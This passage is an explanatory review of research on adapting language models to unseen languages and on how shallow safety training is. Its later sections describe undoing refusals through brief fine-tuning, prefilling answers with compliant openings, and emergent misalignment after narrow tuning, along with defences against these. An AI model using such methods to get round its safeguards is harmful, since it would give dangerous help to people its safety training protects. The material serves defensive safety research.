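An adapter can't help if the tokenizer discards the text before it reaches the network. A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and some tokenizers replace anything they can't build from those pieces with an "unknown" marker. The tokenizer of mBERT, Google's multilingual BERT, was built without text in the scripts of Amharic, Tibetan, Khmer, Divehi and Sinhala. In vocabularies made for these languages, between 66% and 86% of the tokens can't be built from mBERT's pieces. Two different Amharic sentences can therefore reach mBERT as nearly the same sequence of markers, and no later layer can recover the difference.

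Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *UNKs Everywhere*, gave each new language its own vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They trained the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the network, together with a language adapter on the language's Wikipedia, and kept the rest of mBERT frozen. The table gives F1 scores for finding names in 17 languages, averaged over labelled data in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

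| Method | 3 languages in pretraining | 9 new languages, known script | 5 new languages, new script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no language adapter | 55.3 | 35.1 | 6.6 |
| Adapters, old vocabulary | 60.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Adapters, new vocabulary, random starting vectors | 59.1 | 39.0 | 48.1 |
| Adapters, new vocabulary, old vectors copied where tokens match | 64.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 |

For the new scripts, replacing the vocabulary mattered far more than adding adapters to the old one. Where mBERT knew the script, a new vocabulary made little difference if its embeddings started from matching old vectors and hurt performance if they started from random ones. Full fine-tuning of the layers above the new embeddings on labelled English sentences scored 42.0 on the new scripts, against 52.3 for adapters.

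The new embeddings take 10,000 × 768 = 7.68 million trained numbers, about as many as the language adapters in *MAD-X*. To shrink them, Pfeiffer and colleagues approximated mBERT's embedding matrix X as a product:

X ≈ FG

F holds 100 numbers for each token, and G turns them into a vector of 768. For a new language, a new F with 1 million numbers was trained, starting from the old G. When F started from random values, the model scored 49.8 on the new scripts, slightly above the 48.1 of full-size embeddings. The network could therefore represent words in a new script fairly well using directions that came from its old languages. But when the starting values were copied from matching tokens in the old vocabulary, the smaller embeddings scored 48.0 and the full-size ones 52.5.

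Finding names is also an easy test of whether a model has learned a language. Many tokens shared by the old and new vocabularies are names in Latin letters, which a model can recognise without understanding the sentence around them. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore also tested parsing, in which the model must identify which other word each word depends on and the type of relation between them. On Amharic, mBERT chose the right word 10.1% of the time, and the best adapted version 34.8%. When the type of relation also had to be right, the best score was only 13.3%. The adapted model had learned something about Amharic, but much less than its gain on names suggests.

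### Adding languages to BLOOM

*BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to models that answer prompts. BLOOM is a family of open models pretrained on about 350 billion tokens in 46 languages. Yong and colleagues added German, Russian, Bulgarian, Thai, Turkish, Greek, Korean and Guarani, one at a time, to versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They had 100,000 samples of web text (75 to 160 million tokens) for each language except Guarani, for which they had 30,000 sentences (1 million tokens).

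They compared continued pretraining, which could change every weight, with two kinds of adapter, MAD-X and (IA)³. (IA)³ trains only vectors that rescale the network's internal activations. Continued pretraining worked best for the smallest BLOOM model, but adapters worked better for models with more than about 3 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately the two smallest models, with MAD-X adapters, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing gets 33.3%.

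| Model | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million parameters, unadapted | 34.8% | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| 560 million parameters, adapted | 36.8% | 39.9% | 36.0% |
| 1.1 billion parameters, unadapted | 39.6% | 39.6% | 33.4% |
| 1.1 billion parameters, adapted | 42.5% | 40.3% | 37.6% |

These gains are small. Yong and colleagues trained each model once and found that different training settings alone could change accuracy by one or two points. Larger models generally gained more. On a few tests, adapted BLOOM models matched or beat some models whose pretraining included the new languages.

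Yong and colleagues estimate that adding a language takes about 100 million tokens of text, roughly 100,000 times the length of the prompt that Lin and colleagues used to bring out chat behaviour in a base model. With less text, the adapted 3-billion-parameter BLOOM did worse than the unadapted version on some Russian and Turkish tests. In Guarani, adaptation helped only the models above 3 billion parameters, and scores stayed poor.

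Continued pretraining on Russian gave lower perplexity on Russian text than adapters did, but the larger models trained this way did worse on the Russian tasks. Yong and colleagues looked for a reason by checking how often a Russian sentence's internal representation was closest to that of its English translation. With adapters, this happened more often as the models grew, whereas with continued pretraining it happened most often in the smallest model and much less often in the larger ones. They suggest that a large model has room to learn Russian separately from English, which leaves it less able to use its English skills on Russian text. Forgetting may also have contributed, since continued pretraining damaged the models' English.

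If their explanation is right, training an adapter mainly teaches the model to map new words to abilities it already has. A further test on BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned BLOOM, fits this explanation. Training a German adapter directly on BLOOMZ lowered the model's accuracy on the German test from about 38.5% to chance, because plain German text undid some of the instruction tuning. But an adapter trained on the original BLOOM and then moved to BLOOMZ preserved BLOOMZ's accuracy.

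Unlike mBERT, BLOOM can read any script, because its tokenizer falls back on single bytes, as those of most current models do. Yong and colleagues therefore kept the old embeddings frozen and used the embedding adapter from *MAD-X* to adjust them. It splits each vector e into two halves, e₁ and e₂, and computes

o₁ = e₁ + F(e₂)

o₂ = e₂ + G(o₁)

F and G are small trained networks. The calculation can run backwards exactly, with e₂ = o₂ − G(o₁) and then e₁ = o₁ − F(e₂). If e₁ = 2, e₂ = 3, F(3) = 1 and G(3) = 2, then o₁ = 2 + 1 = 3 and o₂ = 3 + 2 = 5. Reversing the steps gives e₂ = 5 − 2 = 3 and e₁ = 3 − 1 = 2. The calculation must be reversible because the model uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them, so one set of trained weights has to work in both directions.

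On the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM, the embedding adapter helped only with German, Bulgarian and Turkish, so most of the benefit came from the adapters in the layers above. LoRA with frozen embeddings may therefore be enough for a new language, provided the tokenizer can represent its text. But splitting an unfamiliar script into bytes produces more tokens, which may be why the 100,000 samples came to 160 million tokens in Greek and 75 million in German.

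### Whether an unseen language is really unseen

BLOOM's developers left Russian and every other language written in Cyrillic out of its pretraining data, yet the unadapted 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% on the Russian test. The score may reflect a clue that requires no knowledge of Russian, such as how many words the two sentences share. The pretraining data may also have contained some Russian, since Yong and colleagues say only that BLOOM had not "intentionally" seen the language.

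Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found non-English text in six datasets used to pretrain supposedly English models. They ran a language classifier on every line, though only on the first 14% of the largest dataset. They estimated that each dataset contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. That was less than 1% of the text, but it included conversations, quotations and word lists with translations.

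They then tested English models on more than 50 languages. In one test, the models labeled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For RoBERTa-Large, whose training text was about 0.78% non-English, accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of that language in the pretraining text. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-Base averaged only 2.65 points below XLM-R, which was deliberately trained on 100 languages.

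A correlation doesn't prove that the stray text caused the ability. The correlations were also weaker for BERT and T5, perhaps because their tokenizers replaced so much foreign text with markers for unknown tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious check is to retrain the models on text known to be entirely English, but they doubt anyone can produce such text at the scale needed, because language classifiers make mistakes. When they sampled lines that the classifier had marked as foreign in one dataset, about a quarter were actually English.

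Even a language that is truly missing from the pretraining data may share words or a script with languages in it. Without a language adapter, mBERT scored 54.6 at finding names in Bhojpuri, which shares a script and many words with Hindi, and 63.8 in Hindi. It scored 53.7 in Guarani, where the longest tokens shared with mBERT's vocabulary include the Spanish words "establecimiento" and "vicepresidente". In Amharic it scored 0.9. Bhojpuri, Guarani and Amharic all count as unseen, but an adapter has much less to add for Bhojpuri than for Amharic.

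### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia, has almost no presence on the web, so a model is very unlikely to have learned it during pretraining. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues used it to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model must translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred pairs of translated sentences. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate by reading the book in its prompt.

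Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book was responsible. They split it into its translated examples (about 18,000 words) and its grammatical explanations (about 81,000), and gave these to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in a prompt. They also trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book, and fine-tuned NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, on the same pairs. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

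| Method | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, word for word | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemini, no material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini, explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini, examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Gemini, whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama with LoRA, no prompt material | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama with LoRA, examples with word-by-word analysis in the prompt | 28.8 | 33.1 |
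| NLLB, fine-tuned | 34.2 | 28.6 |

Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from the examples. It translated into Kalamang better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the book's extra words. The share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. Retrieving five similar examples for each word gave a score of 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than with the whole book, and the prompt was less than a hundredth as long.

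These results favour in-context learning over the adapter, but they come from different models. With analysed examples in its prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 20.3 into Kalamang and 24.7 into English, only slightly better than the Llama adapter without a prompt. Combining the adapter with the examples gave much higher scores than either method alone. The adapter alone translated into Kalamang about as well as the word-for-word dictionary, so it seems to have learned some vocabulary but little about how to build a sentence.

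Gemini's score of 38.9, twice the dictionary's, is some evidence against Petrov and colleagues' prediction that example pairs in a prompt would never teach a model to translate into an unseen language. With the book's sentence pairs, the word list and 400 further pairs, Gemini scored 46.6 translating from Kalamang into English, more than the 41.3 it scored from Guarani without help. The Kalamang test has only 100 fairly easy sentences, however, so these two scores aren't strictly comparable.

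Aycock and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned any grammar by asking Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with its words rearranged. The best prompt combined the book's examples with a list of the language's standard grammatical features, such as its word order, and scored up to 3 points higher than the examples alone. The model could therefore use some grammatical information when it came as a structured list. The book was written for linguists, and a textbook for learners might have helped more. Newer models may also make better use of explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

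Later studies, including *Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026), have used the benchmark to test ways of storing a text before the questions arrive. *SIEVE* uses a shortened book of about 50,000 tokens, mostly a grammar table and word translations, along with about 375 sentence pairs. A good score on this material would be evidence that a method can store vocabulary, but much weaker evidence about grammar, because the shortened book keeps the kind of material that Aycock and colleagues found most useful.

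### Invented tasks and random transformers

A researcher who invents a task can be nearly certain that nobody has written about it before. Petrov and colleagues' counting task and Xu and colleagues' unstated formula were invented tasks, but neither was as rich as a new programming language or an invented language with its own grammar.

The rules of an invented task may be new, but a pretrained model still brings general abilities to it, such as copying and comparing. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, removed those abilities too by using two-layer transformers with random weights. They froze everything except the embeddings and the output layer, so training could change how the input was represented and how the output was read, but not the computation in between.

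They used four tasks. The first is modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and subtracts 199 if the total is 199 or more, so 150 + 100 gives 51. The second is looking up a value in a list. For example, the answer after "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" is 2. The others are adding two 10-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced. The table gives accuracy on test examples. Width is the number of entries in each internal vector.

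| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Looking up a value | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| 10-digit addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

The wide random transformers solved every task. On 10-digit addition, they easily beat a fully trained LSTM of the same width, which scored 53.0%, so the transformer design itself seems to help.

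Zhong and Andreas attribute the effect of width to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many arbitrary functions of its input at once. Training the embeddings steers the input into the few directions where the network computes something useful. A narrow network has fewer directions, so it is less likely to have a useful one.

In modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock, so that adding a number amounts to turning by a certain angle. Fully trained transformers often find the same solution. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network could already do the task and that training found a way to encode it. Another reading is that the circle is a large part of the algorithm and that training put it there. When only the output layer was trained, the network got just 0.4% of new sums right.

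If a skill is latent whenever a suitable encoding brings it out, then this result means that a random transformer has a latent skill at modular addition, although it has learned nothing. A small update that works on a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that pretraining supplied the skill, unless the same kind of update fails on random weights. For balanced brackets, training only the token embeddings and the output layer was enough. With a vocabulary of four tokens, this meant training 2 × 4 × 1,024 = 8,192 parameters, far fewer than in most LoRA adapters.

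Training only the embeddings and output layer of a random transformer works much less well when the task is arbitrary. Zhong and Andreas had transformers of width 128 memorise a random table of 262,144 entries. Fully trained models recalled 80.5% of the entries and stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter. Models with only the embeddings and output layer trained recalled 4.5% and stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter. When random transformers were trained this way on simple children's stories, they wrote grammatical but largely nonsensical text, and needed to be much wider than fully trained models to predict the stories equally well.

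Hsu and Lai's proof about prompting random transformers also holds when the embeddings and output weights are random and untrained. However, its guarantee includes a constant that depends on the particular random weights, so it doesn't establish in advance how good a given network will be.

For more demanding skills, the control gives the opposite result. Yong and colleagues used Russian text to train a BLOOM with random weights, either through adapters or by continued pretraining. Both versions did no better than guessing on the Russian sentence test, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' random network failed at school arithmetic. The Russian text did not teach the model to compare two sentences, so the pretrained BLOOM must have learned most of that ability from its other languages.

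## How thin safety training is

Safety training usually aims to stop a model from using some of what it learned in pretraining, whereas the language experiments were meant to add something pretraining had left out. A base model has processed a lot of text about dangerous subjects, and its developer wants the finished model to decline requests for help with them. Several groups have found that brief further training, even of a small adapter, can undo much of a model's refusal behaviour while leaving its other abilities largely intact. What this implies about tuning in general depends on what safety training changed.

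### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with Meta's and Google's safety-trained versions. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

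Qi and colleagues then made the base models start with openings like these and write the rest themselves, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. Without a forced opening, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the base Gemma to 85.4%. When their answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

By the information test, this is strong evidence of elicitation, since five words can't teach a model how to write a refusal. The base models had learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. But Qi and colleagues supplied the opening only for harmful requests, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could decide which requests to refuse and which to answer, such as a request for a recipe.

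A harmful answer h to a request x consists of a first token h₁ and the rest, so its probability is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest | x, h₁)

Suppose a base model has a 0.7 probability of starting to comply with a harmful request and, once it starts, a 0.9 probability of finishing, so it complies fully with probability 0.63. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but doesn't change the model's behaviour after the first token, the probability of full compliance falls to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in any ordinary test.

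To see whether real models are like this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 requests and measured, at each position, how far the safe model's next-token probabilities p were from the base model's probabilities q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token)), summed over the vocabulary

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the safe model's predictions and the base model's was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. For example, if the safe model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.98 and a complying word 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. If later in the answer the safe model gives two words 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives them 0.58 and 0.42, the divergence is below 0.001. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-2's alignment, with the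 largest differences in roughly the first ten tokens, where their retrained output layer also came closest to the chat model.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training stays shallow because nothing in the usual training rewards a deeper change. In supervised tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never appear, so training rarely penalises them. Similarly, reinforcement learning didn't remove Tan and colleagues' secret codes because the model never produced them.

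A change that shows up in only a few output tokens need not be simple. To begin a reply with "I cannot", the model must already have processed the whole request and classified it. Lin and colleagues also saw the largest differences at the start of ordinary helpful answers, so the pattern isn't specific to safety. The first words determine what kind of text follows, so any training that changes the kind of answer will probably change them.

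### The parts of the network that refusal uses

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, treat refusal as an implicit choice between fulfilling a request and declining it, which safety training teaches the model to make. They sorted the network's units, small components such as neurons, by whether they mattered for safety, for useful work, or for both. Only about 1.3% to 1.4% of the units mattered only for safety.

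Li and Kim also found that most units serve both purposes, so refusal depends on much of the machinery that the model uses for everything else, as well as on this small set of dedicated units. The small share would be expected if safety training added a little switching on top of abilities from pretraining. But it would also be unsurprising for other tuned skills, since Panigrahi and colleagues could transfer most of a tuned skill with 0.01% of the weights.

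*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that deactivating the neurons most important for reasoning badly damaged a model's reasoning but left its safety behaviour largely unchanged, and concludes that refusal doesn't rest on genuine reasoning. That may be true, but a model may not need several steps of reasoning to recognise an obviously harmful request. The paper's stronger evidence is that some answers contained correct reasoning about a request but ended unsafely, while others contained faulty reasoning but ended safely.

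*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training teaches reasoning models to rely on surface cues, such as the format of a request or certain trigger words, because these correlate with refusal in the training data and are easier to learn than harmful intent. The training loss then drops sharply early on, which leaves little pressure to learn better cues. The mathematical analysis is heuristic and uses a simplified model, so it plausibly explains the training curves but does not prove the cause.

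A model that complies with a harmful request often seems to have the knowledge it needs to recognise the harm and decide better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of answers and read the model's internal state there. A linear classifier could use these states to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it became more reliable the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own words. *ThinkSafe* (2026) starts from the same idea. It steers a reasoning model towards refusing harmful requests, then trains the model on the reasoning it writes. The paper reports a good balance between safety and reasoning ability on Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

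These results fit Galichin and colleagues' finding that features already in the base model could partly rebuild the direction that controls refusal. Safety training seems mostly to connect the model's existing ability to recognize harm to its existing ability to decline requests.

Making the connection can sometimes weaken a model's other abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models whose refusals had weakened while they were learning to reason at length. Safety training restored the refusals, but it reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7.09% with the SafeChain dataset and by 30.91% with DirectRefusal, which restored safety more effectively. A change confined to a few opening tokens shouldn't reduce reasoning accuracy by nearly a third. Perhaps training on plain refusals also discouraged long reasoning, or perhaps the updates disturbed units that safety shares with other tasks, which Li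 and Kim's count makes likely. In either case, safety training can change a model considerably more than is necessary to make it refuse.

### What easy removal implies

If a short update on a small amount of data makes a model answer questions it used to decline, the model must already have had the knowledge, because the update is too small to have supplied it. Safety training therefore changed the model's default behavior, much as Slocum and colleagues' training on a false law of gravity did, without erasing the knowledge.

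Experiments that add refusal, with a supplied opening or a retrained output layer, are stronger evidence that refusal was a small change than experiments that remove it, because brief training can also disturb things a model learned thoroughly. For instance, Pletenev and colleagues' adapters made Llama lose many facts it had known reliably. Chen and colleagues also attached their retrained layer to a model that had lost its safety training, and the layer recovered 88% of the effect of alignment without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

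This doesn't show that every tuned behaviour is thin. The same output layer fell well short of the chat model on school arithmetic, and reasoning scores in Raghavendra and colleagues' study kept rising through thousands of examples. A tuned model that has learned Guarani or a list of phone numbers has information its base model lacked. Further training might make it forget that information and so lose an ability, whereas a model that stops refusing gains access to abilities it already had.

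Undoing refusal with a small update doesn't show that small updates can't add skills. Such an update moves the model back towards its base behaviour, which is probably the easiest direction to move it. Small adapters have also taught models new things, such as Petrov and colleagues' counting task and thousands of invented facts.

A small update can also change a model's behaviour far outside its training data. When developers fine-tune a chat model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, the model may start giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) offers a geometric explanation. It proves that the average change on other inputs is at least a constant times γ² times the average change on the tuning examples, where γ measures how strongly the weight directions that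 fit those examples also affect the model's output elsewhere. Keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't remove this effect, since the direction of movement matters as well as its size. The proof assumes squared error and few examples, its guarantee weakens as examples are added, and the experiments used only linear and simple non-linear models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5 models given narrow LoRA training. The researchers tried to predict how well aligned each answer would be after that training, using only the model's activations on the question beforehand. These predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation, which suggests that the narrow training brought out existing tendencies, although the researchers examined one layer at a time and did not try full fine-tuning.

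### Training that reaches further into the answer

If safety training is shallow because it never includes answers that start out harmful, the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful request is followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, as in normal safety training. They mixed these with ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same. Meta's training pipeline isn't public, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-chat instead of repeating its safety training from the start.

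Retraining increased the divergence from the base model at later positions of harmful answers, so the change did reach deeper. When an answer already began with five tokens of compliance, the original model went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. With forty tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. On two other kinds of robustness test using the same 330 requests, the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

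Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has limits. The retrained model kept its refusals better through ordinary further tuning, but it remained vulnerable to deliberate training on harmful examples. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) argue that studies of superficial alignment generally offer no usable remedy beyond this kind of data augmentation. They blame the assumption that a model will work out for itself, during alignment, how to reason about whether a request is safe, and they propose making the safety signal explicit.

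A second remedy protects the opening tokens during later tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the training data. Qi and colleagues multiply the push at position t by a weight

w = 2σ(β · [log p_safe − log p_tuned]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p_safe and p_tuned are the probabilities that the original safe model and the model being tuned give to the token, and β sets how tightly that token position is constrained. When tuning starts, the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1. Suppose tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. With β = 2, w falls to about 0.02, which nearly stops any further change, but with β = 0.1 it is still about 0.89. Qi and colleagues used a β of 0.5 to 2 for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

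They then tuned Llama and Gemma on summaries, database queries and school arithmetic. With the constraint, harmful answers stayed between 1.7% and 3.2%, close to the models' starting rates of 1.5% and 1.8%. Scores on the new tasks were within two points of unconstrained tuning, except that Llama reached only 37.4% on arithmetic instead of 41.7%. Constraining five tokens protected most of the refusal behaviour, which is good evidence that the behaviour depends on those tokens. As a safeguard, though, the method works only where the developer controls the tuning, as in a paid fine-tuning service, because people who have the weights can choose their own training objective.

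Newer methods also push the effect deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with standard direct preference optimisation, a common kind of preference training, by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. The staged method's total suppression was about three times as large on all three models tested, and its average between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, against 3.3 for the standard method. Models trained with the staged method also did better when an answer had already started badly. The unsafe answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the depth may be smaller on unfamiliar requests. The standard method's 3.3 is also well above zero, so "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the effect lies, not a strict boundary.

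### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

All these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep it out by filtering the pretraining data to remove text related to a field of biology that could assist weapons makers. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version a small trained classifier then reviewed some of these. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main pretraining stage, and filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

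The standard benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also built a harder version that gives the model one answer at a time, so it can't compare them. The filtered models scored at chance on that version and matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

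The filtered models resisted acquiring the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text from the field. That is more than ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Training on encyclopedia articles quickly undermined those safeguards but did not change what the filtered models knew about the field.

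This is the absence test on a large scale. A little training brought out knowledge that pretraining had supplied, but a model had to learn missing knowledge slowly from new text. The 300 million tokens were two passes over roughly 150 million tokens, similar to the 100 million that Yong and colleagues recommend for adding a language. Half the training runs used LoRA and half used full fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues report only the average of the two, so the experiment can't show whether an adapter recovers missing knowledge more slowly than full fine-tuning.

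Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could still use those facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that uses LoRA adapters to scramble the model's activations on harmful text, blocked this kind of use, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. None of the defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool good enough to find the text could usually read it without the model's help.

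Their attempt to go further and teach the models false information about the field failed. They had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and mixed these into the last stage of pretraining. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the benchmark, perhaps because any biology-related text helped them guess. Slocum and colleagues had more success with large, consistent sets of documents. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote each document separately and suspect that the false documents therefore didn't form a coherent picture.

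Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. When other groups filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering removes knowledge better than it removes propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. They present this as speculation, and they tested filtering in only one field. If they are right, filtering can't replace safety training, because refusal is a propensity.

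Scale is the main open problem. The models were much weaker than other open models of their size, and a stronger one might infer some of the missing facts from the neighbouring science that the filter left in. O'Brien says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts, that a filtering study by Anthropic reached similar results. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run many more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, and note that the benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.
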